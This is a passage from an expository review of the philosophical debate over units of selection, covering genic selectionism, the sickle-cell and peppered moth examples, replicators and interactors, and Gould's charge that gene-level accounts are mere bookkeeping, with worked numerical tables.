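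These objections weaken the proposal about direct action less than the one about explanation. Light, stored sugar and height are all features of the plant, so moving along the chain between them doesn't change the level at which selection acts. In ordinary cases, Mayr and Gould were right that selection acts directly on organisms. But they were right because organisms live, die and reproduce at different rates. A genic selectionist can accept all of this and still hold that differences between genes are among the causes.

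## The reply that other genes are part of the environment (1988 to 2014)

Sober and Lewontin's same-direction test implies that there is no selection for the sickle-cell allele S, because S helps children whose other allele is A and harms children whose other allele is S. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher (1988), in *The Return of the Gene*, answered that traits often help in one environment and harm in another, and that people don't normally conclude that such traits aren't causes. They argued that alleles, including the two in a pair, "form parts of one another's environments". This extends Williams's idea that a gene has to succeed among the other genes in its population.

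Sterelny and Kitcher claimed less than Williams and Dawkins had. They accepted that several descriptions of the same case of selection could be equally good, and insisted only that one of the best would always treat genes as the causes.

### One allele in two environments

The symbol w_AS usually means the fitness of a child with one A allele and one S allele. Sterelny and Kitcher read it as the fitness of A in environment S. It is also the fitness of S in environment A, since both alleles survive if the child does.

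This makes a difference when S is at its equilibrium frequency of 1/9. In the earlier example, 8,100 conceptions contained 16,200 alleles, and the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS were 0.9, 1 and 0.2. Sorting the alleles by partner gives:

| Partner | A, before and after selection | S, before and after selection | Share of S, before and after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1,600 → 1,600 | 200 → 40 | 11.1% → 2.4% |
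| A | 12,800 → 11,520 | 1,600 → 1,600 | 11.1% → 12.2% |
| Either | 14,400 → 13,120 | 1,800 → 1,640 | 11.1% → 11.1% |

Nothing seems to happen in the bottom row, which was Sober and Lewontin's complaint about averages. The rows above it show strong selection against S among alleles with an S partner and weaker selection for S among the much larger number with an A partner, and the two effects cancel out. A gene-level description that keeps the environments separate therefore shows that selection continues at the equilibrium. It also passes the same-direction test within each environment, because A always does better than S when paired with an S and always does worse when paired with an A.

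Sterelny and Kitcher compared heterozygote superiority to the hawk-dove game, a standard model of animals competing for food. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with each other and retreat from hawks. Suppose the food is worth 2 points and an injury costs 6. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the food or getting hurt, so they average −2. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each. If 10% of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 1.6 points from a random encounter and a dove 0.9. If half are hawks, a hawk averages 0 and a dove 0.5. The averages are equal when a third are hawks.

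In the game, the payoff from meeting a given kind of opponent is fixed, but the chance of meeting that kind changes, just as an allele's chance of having an S partner changes with the frequency of S. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection and attribute it to the behaviour of individual animals, not to pairs of opponents. Anyone who accepts that has to explain why pairs of alleles should be treated differently.

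A hawk and a dove get different payoffs from their encounter, whereas the two alleles in an AS child survive or die together. That gives some reason to treat the pair as a single thing that selection acts on, but it doesn't make the frequency dependence of S spurious.

### Dark moths in clean patches

Sterelny and Kitcher also used the peppered moth, a textbook case of natural selection. In industrial Britain, soot darkened the trees where the moths rested, and the dark form became common because birds found the pale form more easily. But even a polluted wood may contain clean patches, where dark moths are easier to see than pale ones.

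Suppose that 90% of moths rest on sooty trees and 10% on clean ones. Dark moths have a 60% chance of surviving on sooty trees and a 30% chance on clean trees, and the chances are reversed for pale moths. On average, 57% of dark moths and 33% of pale moths survive, so the dark form spreads. But dark colour harms the dark moths that rest on clean trees, so according to the same-direction test, there was no selection for dark colour in this wood. Almost every biologist would say that there was.

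A defender of the test could treat the patches separately, and say that there was selection for dark colour on the sooty trees and against it on the clean ones. That is reasonable, but Sterelny and Kitcher had separated alleles by partner in the same way, so a genic selectionist may do that too. If the defender averages over the whole wood instead, it is hard to see why averaging over partners isn't also legitimate.

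Another possible defence of the test is that the selection was for camouflage, which helps a moth on any tree. But camouflage is a relation between a moth and the bark behind it, and an allele can have a similar relation to its partner. In the sickle-cell case, the helpful relation is being paired with a different allele. This defence also requires giving up the usual statement that there was selection for dark colour, and saving the test doesn't seem a good enough reason to do that.

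The moths are a strong counterexample to the test as Sober and Lewontin stated it, but they don't show that an allele's partner is an environment in every sense that matters. A moth does nothing to build the tree it lands on, whereas the two alleles in a child both help to make the haemoglobin the child needs to survive. Sterelny and Kitcher could answer that many animals partly build their own surroundings, as beavers do with their dams.

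### What counts as a cause

The philosopher Kenneth Waters (1991), in *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, rejected two assumptions behind the criticism of genic selection. One was that every case of selection has only one correct description of the forces at work and the levels at which they act. The other was that a cause must make its effect more probable in at least one set of background circumstances and less probable in none. He called this rule "Pareto-style", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The same-direction test applies much the same rule to fitness.

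Waters tried the approach on the t allele in house mice, a case that even Williams had accepted as group selection. The allele spreads by meiotic drive, but Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn found that males with two t alleles are sterile. Given these two effects, t should have been more common in wild populations than it was. But mice live in small breeding groups, and if every male in a group has two t alleles, the group leaves no young and dies out. Lewontin and Dunn's model therefore included selection among sperm, among mice and among groups.

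To describe all this at the level of genes, one sorts the copies of t by partner, then by the sex of the mouse, then by the kind of group the mouse lives in. The overall fitness of t is its average fitness across these settings, weighted by how often each occurs. In Waters's view, what looks like selection at several levels can then be described as several processes acting on genes in different genetic environments. He saw no reason to think that this description misrepresented the causes. Biologists would still have to find out how often groups die out.

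In *Contextual Unanimity and the Units of Selection Problem*, Stuart Glennan (2002) agreed that critics had shown the same-direction test to be flawed. He traced the flaw to the general view that a cause must have the same kind of effect in every context. He proposed replacing that view with one based on mechanisms, meaning the parts and interactions through which a cause produces its effect.

The S allele contributes to both anaemia and protection against malaria through the same change in haemoglobin, so on Glennan's proposal it can be a cause even though its effect on fitness changes direction. But the mechanism also includes red cells and children, which fits the view that selection acts on organisms. The proposal removes an objection to genic causes without showing that the gene-level description is as good as any other.

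### Lloyd's charge of borrowing

Lloyd (2005) made the most sustained criticism in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*. She argued that the gene-level accounts take their causal content from models of higher-level interactors, the entities on which selection acts directly. Sterelny and Kitcher's average fitness for A, p w_AA + q w_AS, contains two numbers that geneticists ordinarily call genotype fitnesses. Calling w_AS the fitness of A in environment S doesn't introduce a new cause. In the mouse example, Waters likewise took Lewontin and Dunn's discovery about groups and called the groups environments.

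Lloyd then asked how a genic selectionist knows which features of an allele's surroundings to separate, since every allele has countless neighbours and most make no difference. She found that Sterelny and Kitcher suggested Brandon's screening-off test and Waters suggested Lloyd's own additivity criterion, each with a new definition of the environment. Biologists and philosophers had developed both methods to identify interactors. Yet Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters had written together in 1990 that asking about the real unit of selection was "an exercise in muddled metaphysics". In her view, they had taken sides in a dispute they claimed to have made unnecessary, and they had not defended their choice.

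This convincingly answers the claim that the dispute was unnecessary. Someone who doesn't know that sterile groups die out can't construct the right environments for t, and they can only find that out by investigating groups.

The charge that gene-level accounts have no causes of their own is weaker. How biologists obtain a number doesn't determine what it describes. They can learn how a hawk fares against a dove only by watching both animals, but the result is still a fact about the hawk. Lloyd's point is stronger for the two alleles in an AS child, because there is only one survival rate to measure, and the gene-level account assigns it to each allele.

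Waters replied in *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay* (2005). He argued that the competing accounts of the sickle-cell case agree about which causes exist but divide them up differently. He also applied the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, under suitable conditions, would change the second. Waters concluded that Sober's distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it separates real causes from mere correlates, but doesn't favour genotypes over genes, since changing a child's allele can change the child's chance of survival.

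Lloyd replied in *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* that Waters had not met her challenge to produce gene-level causes that did not depend on higher-level models. She and Waters agreed that only a single cause operates in all the models, so she saw nothing left for a distinct genic account to describe. She called his ideas about dividing causes "ideas in search of an example".

By this stage Waters and Lloyd agreed about everything that happens to a child with sickle-cell trait. Waters's position is coherent as long as a genic selectionist claims only to describe familiar causes in another way. Lloyd is right that his position can't support the stronger claim that genes provide an independent explanation, one that someone could accept or reject without first knowing about organisms and groups.

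### Translating between genes and groups

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, worked out how to translate one kind of description into the other. They wrote mainly about groups of organisms, but a pair of alleles in one body can be treated as a group of two.

Suppose that a group of n members has i members of type A, and the rest are of type B. An individualist description gives the average number of copies that each A leaves, α_i, and the number that each B leaves, β_i. A multi-level description gives the group's total output, π_i, and the share of that output that is A, φ_i. For a group that contains both types and leaves any copies at all,

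π_i = i α_i + (n − i) β_i

φ_i = i α_i / π_i.

These equations also work in reverse:

α_i = φ_i π_i / i

β_i = (1 − φ_i) π_i / (n − i).

For the sickle-cell fitnesses, counting each allele in a surviving child as one copy gives:

| Pair | Copies left by each A | Copies left by each S | Total copies | Share that are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | none present | 1.8 | 1 |
| AS | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
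| SS | none present | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two middle columns contain four numbers about alleles. The last two contain three totals and one share that isn't obvious in advance, the 1/2 for AS. Anyone who has either set of four numbers can calculate the other, so this conversion loses no information, unlike the calculation of average allelic fitnesses from genotype fitnesses.

Which set is clearer depends on the case. An AS parent normally passes on either allele with equal probability. The genotype description represents this as a single share of 1/2, while the gene-level description represents it as two separate fitnesses that always happen to be equal. But in a male mouse with one t allele, the share may be far from 1/2. If t's share were 90% and the total were 2, each t would leave 1.8 copies and each normal allele 0.2. These gene-level numbers show directly how much one allele gains at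 its partner's expense. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommended switching between the perspectives for this sort of reason.

Both descriptions also include the number of groups of each composition, so the translation can't show that a model with only allele frequencies and one average fitness per allele would predict equally well.

### A claimed difference in predictions

Nearly everyone in the dispute had assumed that gene-level and genotype models make the same predictions. In *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection* (2006), Brandon and Nijhout argued that the predictions differ. If they were right, observation could settle the dispute without agreement about what a cause is.

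Their argument brings in genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies that occurs because every real population is finite. Take a locus where both homozygotes have a fitness of 1 − s and the heterozygote has a fitness of 1, so that selection favours equal frequencies of A and a. If p is the frequency of A, the allelic fitnesses are w_A = 1 − ps and w_a = 1 − (1 − p)s. Brandon and Nijhout measured selection at the gene level by the amount by which A's fitness falls short of a's, as a proportion of a's:

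s* = 1 − w_A / w_a = s(2p − 1) / (1 + ps − s).

A 1979 textbook by the biologist J. Roughgarden had compared selection with drift by multiplying s by four times the effective population size, N. When 4Ns is far above 1, selection keeps most populations near the equilibrium, and when it is far below 1, drift removes most of the variation. Brandon and Nijhout set the limits at 10 and 0.1 and applied them to 4Ns* as well.

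With N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, 4Ns is 400 at every frequency, so selection dominates according to the genotype model. But when p is 0.5, s* is zero, so 4Ns* is too. Brandon and Nijhout concluded that the genic selectionist must predict that drift will dominate the change to the next generation. When p is 0.51, s* is about 0.0021 and 4Ns* is about 8, so neither selection nor drift dominates by Brandon and Nijhout's limits.

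In *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?*, Naftali Weinberger replied that they had changed the quantity without changing the limits. He compared this to defining one runner as much faster than another if she is at least one kilometre per hour faster, then switching to miles and requiring at least one mile per hour. The runners' speeds would be the same, but whether she counted as much faster could depend on which definition was used.

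Translating the limits properly makes them depend on p. If p is above 0.5, selection dominates when

s* ≥ (2p − 1) / (0.4N + p − 1)

and drift dominates when

s* ≤ (2p − 1) / (40N + p − 1).

For the same population, the results are:

| Frequency of A | 4Ns* | Result with a limit of 10 | Translated limit for 4Ns* | Result with the translated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | Drift dominates | 0 | Undetermined |
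| 0.51 | 8.4 | Neither dominates | 0.2 | Selection dominates |
| 0.55 | 42 | Selection dominates | 1.0 | Selection dominates |

When the frequency is exactly 0.5, s* is zero whatever the value of s, so it can't show which process dominates. Weinberger accepted this but pointed out that leaving the question open is different from making a false prediction. Once the frequency moves away from 0.5, the two models agree again.

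The models also give the same predictions for the generation Brandon and Nijhout relied on. In the standard model of drift, the next generation's 2,000 alleles are drawn at random from a pool of eggs and sperm. If p is 0.5, selection of this kind leaves the pool at 50% A, so the probabilities for the next generation are the same as they would be without selection. The frequency of A will typically move about one percentage point up or down, and has only about a 2% chance of staying at exactly 0.5.

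Selection makes a difference after that, because it tends to return the allele frequency to 0.5. At 0.51 this effect is weak, about 0.05 of a percentage point per generation, and chance typically moves the frequency much further. But selection always favours the rarer allele, and more strongly as the frequency gets further from 0.5. A rough calculation suggests that selection would usually keep the frequency between 0.43 and 0.57. With drift alone, one allele would disappear after about 2,800 generations on average.

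A gene-level model that kept s* at zero forever would wrongly predict that disappearance. One that recalculated s* each generation would predict the same fluctuations as the genotype model. Brandon and Nijhout anticipated part of this reply and said the real difference was that only the genotype model shows selection actively maintaining the equilibrium. As Weinberger objected, they did not identify an observation that the two models would predict differently. Their point about explanation is good, but they had set out not to rely on disputed views about explanation.

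### What the gene-level model has to include

Weinberger still sided with the older criticism that allelic fitnesses leave out information. He used a case from the geneticists Naoyuki Takahata and Masatoshi Nei, in which the same allelic fitnesses could result either from heterozygote superiority or from genotype fitnesses that change with allele frequency. It is possible to construct an exact example with s = 0.1:

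| Frequency of A | Fitness of A | Fitness of a | AA, Aa, aa if heterozygotes are fittest | AA, Aa, aa if the rarer allele helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.998, 0.958, 0.918 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.918, 0.958, 0.998 |

The last column might describe a population in which parasites adapt to whichever allele is common. At a frequency of 0.5, genotype makes no difference to survival in this population, but heterozygotes have a clear advantage in the other. Yet each allele has the same average fitness in both populations at every frequency, not just the three in the table, so we couldn't distinguish the populations from these averages alone, however long we recorded them.

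Sterelny and Kitcher's description does distinguish the two populations, because at a frequency of 0.5 the fitness of A beside a is 1 in one and 0.95 in the other. The criticism therefore defeats a gene-level model that gives each allele only an average fitness, but not one that gives it a separate fitness for each partner.

Lewontin argued, in correspondence that Lloyd reports, that a model needs not only those separate fitnesses but also how often each pairing of alleles occurs. The allele frequencies p and q determine this only if mating is random. Suppose that S is at 1/9 but relatives often have children together, so that 20% of S copies are paired with another S, compared with 11% under random mating. The average fitness of S is then 0.84 and that of A is 0.91, so S would fall from 11.1% to about 10.3% in one generation. Someone who knew the allele frequencies and all the fitnesses,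 but assumed random mating, would wrongly predict no change.

A biologist could avoid the problem by measuring the average fitnesses again every generation, but could not then forecast the next ones. Forecasting over several generations requires the fitness of each allele in each relevant setting, the frequency of those settings, and a rule for how new settings arise through mating and inheritance. A gene-level model with all three matches the genotype model because it contains the same information.

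Genotype models also depend on facts about single alleles. Survivors don't pass on their genotypes whole, so calculating the next generation requires working out which alleles enter their eggs and sperm and how these combine. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008), in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*, argued that most models of sexually reproducing populations have to move back and forth between genes and genotypes, and that unstated assumptions usually hide these steps.

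Both kinds of model become more complicated when other loci matter. In Hedrick's figures for Kenya, the effect of S depends on which allele it is paired with and on whether a child has zero, one or two chromosomes with the α-globin deletion. S therefore needs a separate fitness for each of six combinations. Another locus with two alleles that affected survival could raise the number to 18. Treating other genes as environment preserves the claim that genes are causes, but loses most of the simplicity of Williams's one number per allele.

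## Replicators, interactors and Gould's charge of bookkeeping (1980 to 2002)

Sterelny and Kitcher defended genes as causes by treating an allele's partner as part of its environment. Hull and Dawkins had offered a simpler defence of the gene's-eye view in the early 1980s, but it concedes more. They accepted that selection acts directly on organisms, as Mayr and Gould had insisted, and held that genes matter because they are what organisms pass on.

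### Two jobs for one phrase

In "Individuality and Selection" (1980), Hull argued that biologists were using "unit of selection" for two different roles. In his definitions, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a replicator is an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication. An interactor is an entity that interacts directly with its environment as a cohesive whole so that replication is differential, meaning that some replicators leave more copies than others. In natural selection, interactors die out or multiply at different rates, which causes the replicators that produced them to persist at different rates.

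In the peppered moth, the colour alleles are replicators because parents pass them on to their offspring, and the moths are interactors because they are what birds eat. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) credits the distinction with clearing up a good deal of confusion. He suggests that Dawkins and Gould agreed on the recipe for evolution by selection, but that Dawkins stressed how structure passes from one generation to the next, while Gould stressed what directly affects survival and reproduction.

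Dawkins introduced a similar pair of terms in 1982, in his book *The Extended Phenotype* and in an essay. He defined a replicator as anything that is copied, and a vehicle as a fairly discrete entity that houses replicators and "can be regarded as a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators". He had already called people and other organisms "robot vehicles" in the preface to *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Unlike "vehicle", Hull's term "interactor" does not suggest that organisms work for their genes.

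Hull and Dawkins also disagreed about whether an asexual organism could be a replicator. Hull thought it could, since its offspring have nearly the same structure. Dawkins counted only its genome as one. An asexual insect that loses a leg still has young with six legs, but they would inherit a change in the DNA of her eggs.

| Entity | Is it a replicator? | Is it an interactor? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour allele in a moth | Yes | No |
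| Moth | No, since it passes on only half its alleles to each offspring | Yes |
| Asexual insect | Yes for Hull, no for Dawkins | Yes |
| Transposon, a DNA sequence that can spread copies of itself within a genome | Yes | Yes |

Biologists still use this vocabulary. *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning* (2026), for example, considers which roles genes, nuclei and spores might fill in fungi that live in plant roots.

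### What the distinction gains and what it costs

A defender of the gene's-eye view can use Hull's distinction to answer the bookkeeping objection. Genes are worth counting because organisms copy them and pass them on, and counting them needn't imply that they interact directly with the environment.

This reply keeps Williams's argument from permanence, which is the better of his two. Selection can build something as complex as an eye only if small improvements last long enough for others to be added to them. *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025) still defends the Dawkins–Hull view for this reason, as the formulation of natural selection that accounts for complex adaptation.

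The reply also deals with Gould's 1977 complaint that selection can't see genes. Dawkins wrote in 1982 that genes do not "literally face the cutting edge of natural selection", but that their phenotypic effects do.

The drawback is that the thesis no longer answers Mayr's question about what selection acts on. An allele for giving alarm calls, for instance, is a replicator whether it spreads because calling helps the caller escape or because flocks with many callers do better than others. Finding out which happened requires studying birds and flocks. Someone who believed that selection never acts on single genes could still accept that the allele is what the birds pass on.

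Some biologists nevertheless used the word as if it settled the matter. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* quotes Richard Alexander's 1979 statement that Williams had argued that selection is hardly ever effective on anything but "genetic replicators". But Williams argued against group selection on the grounds that it is usually weak compared with selection among individuals. That is a claim about interactors, and its truth doesn't depend on what organisms pass on.

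### Gould's ledger

Gould made his case most sharply in 1992, when he reviewed the philosopher Helena Cronin's *The Ant and the Peacock* for The New York Review of Books. Cronin had argued that genes are the only serious candidates for units of selection, because natural selection is about the survival of replicators, and genes can be replicators but organisms and groups can't.

Gould denied that only genes replicate faithfully enough to be units of selection. He granted that sexual reproduction breaks up an organism's genotype, but argued that a species splits into daughter species much as an asexual organism divides. Dogs, for example, resemble their wolf ancestors more than they resemble any other species. He also thought that faithful copying was the wrong test, or at best an insufficient one, because organisms do the fighting, cooperating, breeding and dying.

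Gould then proposed a reason why gene selectionism had seemed attractive. Wimsatt had used the bookkeeping metaphor in 1980, but Gould added an explanation of why the books are best kept at the level of genes. Genes are inside organisms, organisms belong to populations, and populations belong to species. When a species dies out, its populations, organisms and genes go with it, but a change among genes need not affect anything larger. If a transposon goes from 50 copies to 60 in every animal in a population and harms none of them, the genomes have changed, but the same animals survive and breed.

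Changes at every level therefore show up among the genes, while changes among genes may not show up at higher levels. Gould thought this asymmetry had led people to mistake the place where all changes are recorded for the place where they all originate, and he objected that "scribes are not agents" and "bookkeeping is not causality."

Gould accepted that selection sometimes acts on genes. He counted the spread of transposons within genomes as an example, because there the genes themselves multiply at different rates. He objected to the claim that selection acts only on genes.

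### Ten species of cat

Gould illustrated the asymmetry with an imaginary lineage of cats containing two groups, A and B, of five species each. The groups compete entirely through the extinction and splitting of species. Ten million years later, every species in group A has died out and group B has grown to fifteen species. Gould said that the lineage's genetic makeup has changed, but "no causal process has operated at the gene level".

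To see how the record works, suppose that the ten species have equal populations, and that every cat in group A has an allele for spots and every cat in group B has one for a plain coat. Suppose also that an allele at another locus has a frequency of 40% in each species.

| | Ten million years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Species in group A | 5 | 0 |
| Species in group B | 5 | 15 |
| Frequency of the plain-coat allele | 50% | 100% |
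| Frequency of the allele at the other locus | 40% | 40% |

The formula for allelic fitness gives the right result for the coat colours. Each species in group B has left three species on average and each in group A has left none, so the plain-coat allele has a fitness of 3 and the mean is 1.5. Multiplying the allele's old frequency of 0.5 by 3/1.5 gives its new frequency, 1. But if coat colour had nothing to do with which species survived, the allele spread only because it was present in the group that did well, and the calculation doesn't show this.

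The example refutes the inference from the record to the cause, much as Sober and Lewontin had refuted the argument from parsimony.

The last row of the table is an exception to the asymmetry as Gould stated it, which was that a disturbance at one level must shuffle every level below it. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, similarly call the sorting of lower levels a necessary consequence of sorting at higher ones. In that row, the frequency of the allele at the other locus doesn't change, because the allele was as common in the species that died out as in the survivors. Sober and Lewontin's population in which both homozygotes die is another exception, since its allele frequencies stay constant. Gene frequencies are therefore a less complete record than Gould supposed, which strengthens his warning against inferring causes from them.

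His remark that nothing causal happened at the gene level is harder to accept as a general lesson. Suppose that an allele made the young of the species in group B travel further from home, so that these species lived over wider areas and therefore lasted longer. Replacing that allele in every cat would have shrunk the species' ranges and made them more likely to die out. The species would still be the interactors, since they were what died out or split, but the allele would be one of the causes of their success.

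The alleles in the survivors of one generation record what selection has just done, but they also help cause what happens next, because they help determine what bodies the next generation will have. A shop's accounts have no comparable effect on the goods on its shelves. The asymmetry does make a change in gene frequency poor evidence about where selection acted, but it doesn't follow that genes are never causes.

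### Emergent properties and sterile ants

Gould needed another argument to show that selection acts on organisms and not on their genes, and he based it on what he called emergent properties. In a footnote he defined a feature as emergent if building it requires non-additive interaction among its components. If D is just the sum of A, B and C, nothing about D is emergent. Gould argued that most properties of organisms come from interactions among genes, so nobody can adequately predict them from the genes taken separately. He concluded that since selection acts on these properties, genes can't be its exclusive units.

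This resembles Wimsatt's additivity criterion, but Wimsatt asked whether contributions to fitness add up, while Gould asked whether contributions to anatomy, physiology and behaviour do, and the answers can differ. Suppose each copy of an allele makes a plant 10 cm taller, so that the three genotypes are 40, 50 and 60 cm tall. Height is then additive and not emergent. But if shade kills the shortest plants and wind breaks the tallest, the heterozygotes are the fittest, and the allele helps some of its carriers and harms others, just as S does.

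The opposite can happen too. An eye is the product of many interacting genes, yet a particular allele might slightly sharpen the sight of every animal that has it. Such an allele could pass even Sober and Lewontin's same-direction test.

Godfrey-Smith separates the question of how each generation rebuilds a complex body from the question of how offspring inherit the differences between their parents and other members of the population. He thinks the whole life cycle is the right concept for answering the first. Gould's argument from emergence is mostly about rebuilding bodies, whereas natural selection depends on inherited differences. Genes could be inseparable in building an eye even though one difference between alleles has a simple effect on how well the eye works.

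Gould also accepted a gene-level explanation that seems to be more than bookkeeping. Ants had puzzled Darwinians because sterile workers spend their lives helping their mother raise other offspring. In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained such behaviour by counting copies of genes in relatives as well as in the helper's own young. In Gould's illustration, a person can die to save three full siblings or survive and let them die. Each sibling shares half the person's genes, so the sacrifice saves one and a half times as many copies as it loses.

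He called this the greatest success of the gene's point of view, and said researchers had confirmed the model in many cases, including the sterility of social insects. A letter to The New York Review of Books complained that he had begun the review by saying the ants' altruism remained unexplained, but later accepted Cronin's explanation. He did think that human kindness to people who aren't relatives remained unexplained.

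If counting gene copies explains why worker ants give up breeding, it does more than record the results of selection. Gould could answer that ants and their colonies are still what live or die, and that the calculation uses facts about what workers do for their relatives. That would be a fair answer about interactors, but he would also be conceding that a gene-level description can explain an adaptation even when selection doesn't act on genes directly.

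### From emergent features to emergent fitness

By 1999, Gould had stopped requiring emergent features. Gould and Lloyd hold that interactors are the causal units of selection, and that their approach works with "emergent fitnesses, not with emergent features". In their approach, selection acts on a larger unit if one of its traits affects how well the unit survives and multiplies in a way that selection among its parts doesn't account for, even if that trait is a simple average or proportion.

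Variety within a species is a good example. Suppose the climate is equally likely to become much warmer or much colder, and that heat-tolerant animals survive only if it warms and cold-tolerant animals survive only if it cools.

| Members of the species | If the climate warms | If the climate cools | Chance that the species survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heat-tolerant | All survive | All die | 1/2 |
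| All cold-tolerant | All die | All survive | 1/2 |
| Half of each | Half survive | Half survive | 1 |

Every animal has a 1/2 chance of surviving, whichever species it belongs to, but the mixed species is twice as likely to survive. Its mixture is only a proportion, so it isn't an emergent feature in Gould's 1992 sense, and it need not have evolved because it protects the species. The frequency of heat tolerance goes to 100% or zero depending on the climate, and we can't tell from either figure that the mixed species was certain to survive.

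The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that palaeontologists have applied this approach to fossil snails, studying how widely species were distributed and how much they varied. It also reports that researchers now regard the size of a species' geographic range as a well-established trait on which species selection can act.

Gould and Lloyd propose conditions for a "Darwinian individual", their term for a causal agent in natural selection. It must have a distinct beginning and end, and be stable enough in between. It must produce offspring that resemble it more than they resemble others in its generation, and its traits must affect its reproductive success through its interaction with the environment. They argue that organisms meet these conditions virtually all the time, species nearly all the time, and local populations often enough to matter. Genes meet them when they can multiply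 at different rates within an organism.

Species don't have to resemble organisms in other ways. An organism's parts depend on one another so closely that its body suppresses most competition between them, but a species doesn't suppress competition among its members. Features that evolved because they helped organisms can therefore affect how long a species lasts, even though species selection didn't produce them. Gould and Lloyd thought biologists had underrated species selection because they expected it to produce adaptations like those of organisms.

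Gould and Lloyd still consider genes the best units for bookkeeping, because genes replicate faithfully and are the lowest level that biologists can record reliably. But Gould and Lloyd count only interactors as causal agents, which settles part of the dispute by definition. On their account, the S allele in a child isn't an interactor, yet replacing it would change the child's chance of survival. They can consistently deny that S is a causal agent of selection, but it doesn't follow that S has no causal effect on who survives.

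Gould's last and longest statement of the position was *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), published in the year he died. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he organised it around three principles he found in Darwin: agency (selection acts on organisms), efficacy (selection produces new species) and scope (small changes accumulate over long periods). The hierarchical theory revises the first principle by making organisms one kind of agent among several, from genes up to species and whole branches of the evolutionary tree. The challenge to the gene-centred view was part of a larger attempt to explain the history of life without simply extrapolating from competition between organisms.

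### Whether Dawkins and Gould disagreed

Dawkins had answered much of this in 1982. He wrote that the argument over groups and organisms was a factual dispute about where selection is most effective, while his own point was about "what we ought to mean when we talk about a unit of selection". He added that there should be no controversy over replicators versus vehicles, because "replicator survival and vehicle selection are two aspects of the same process".

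Gould took such statements as a retreat. *The Extended Phenotype* opens by comparing natural selection to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. Dawkins suggested that one can likewise view selection from the organism's side or the gene's. Gould called this a "fatal concession" because it contradicted the earlier claim that genes are the true and exclusive causes. He was right that the two claims don't fit together. But two descriptions can be equally valid without either being a mere record, and someone who gives up the claim that only genes are causes can still hold that genes are causes.

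Dawkins did engage with the factual dispute over species selection. *A Crash Course in Multi-Level Selection Theory* quotes a passage in which he accepts, for the sake of argument, that natural selection can work at many levels, but points out that any given amount of evolutionary change requires a minimum number of replacements of one replicator by another. If a complex organ takes 1,000 successive replacements and species split every 100,000 years, evolving it by replacing one kind of species with another would take at least 100 million years. In an animal that breeds every year, evolving it by replacing genes would take only a million years, even if each replacement needed 1,000 generations.

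This is a strong argument against the claim that species selection built eyes or wings. It is much weaker against Gould and Lloyd, who say that species selection needn't build adaptations. Such selection might instead explain why some groups contain many more species than others.

The simplest defence of Dawkins against Gould's bookkeeping charge is that they were asking different questions. Gould asked which entities deal directly with the environment, and it would be absurd to answer that only genes do. Dawkins asked what adaptations ultimately exist to benefit, and he answered that it was the replicator, because a true unit of selection must itself survive or fail to survive, and vehicles are mortal, as the biologist John Maynard Smith noted in his review of Dawkins. On this reading, Gould's objection does not apply to Dawkins's thesis, which never required genes to be the only interactors.

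The defence works, but the thesis it leaves Dawkins with has its own problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, strictly speaking, replicators don't survive for long either, and only their copies do. Godfrey-Smith argues that there are facts about which entities survived and multiplied because of a trait, but he doubts that there is any further fact about who "ultimately" benefits. He considers the rest of the talk about benefit and ownership to be metaphor.

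Dawkins's question has some practical use. Snails infected with parasitic flukes sometimes grow thicker shells, and he suggested that this might serve the flukes' genes at the snails' expense. A biologist who asked only how the thick shell helps the snail could miss that possibility. The example supports the claim that the gene's-eye view can provide good explanations, which is separate from the claim that selection acts on genes.

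### What a replicator causes

Dawkins's own definitions allow a gene to be a replicator without being a cause of its own spread. He defined an active replicator as "a replicator that has some causal influence on its own probability of being propagated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Passive replicators have no effect on phenotypes, but a passive stretch of DNA can still become common by hitchhiking.

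Calling a gene an active replicator makes the causal claim that the gene influences its own chance of being copied. But Sober and Lewontin had disputed whether an allele such as S has a single influence of this kind, and a new term can't settle that dispute.

Godfrey-Smith gives a more careful account of what replicators do. He defines Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. A page on a photocopier meets this condition even though it can't copy itself. Thumbs reappear in every generation but fail the condition, because a parent who loses a thumb doesn't pass on the loss.

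So a replicator causes its copies to resemble it, but it doesn't necessarily affect how many copies are made. The page on a photocopier determines what the copies look like, while the number depends on what someone wants them for. If people copy the page because it has a good joke on it, its content affects the number too, and it is an active replicator. Nobody could tell that the joke mattered just from knowing that the machine copies pages faithfully.

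Godfrey-Smith also recommends dropping the idea that genes replicate themselves. Lewontin had objected that genes can no more make themselves than they can make a protein, because a complex machinery of proteins copies them. Godfrey-Smith thinks the replicator concept does not support Dawkins's claim that replicators indirectly control what evolution produces. He suggests that "replicatee" would be a better word in many cases.

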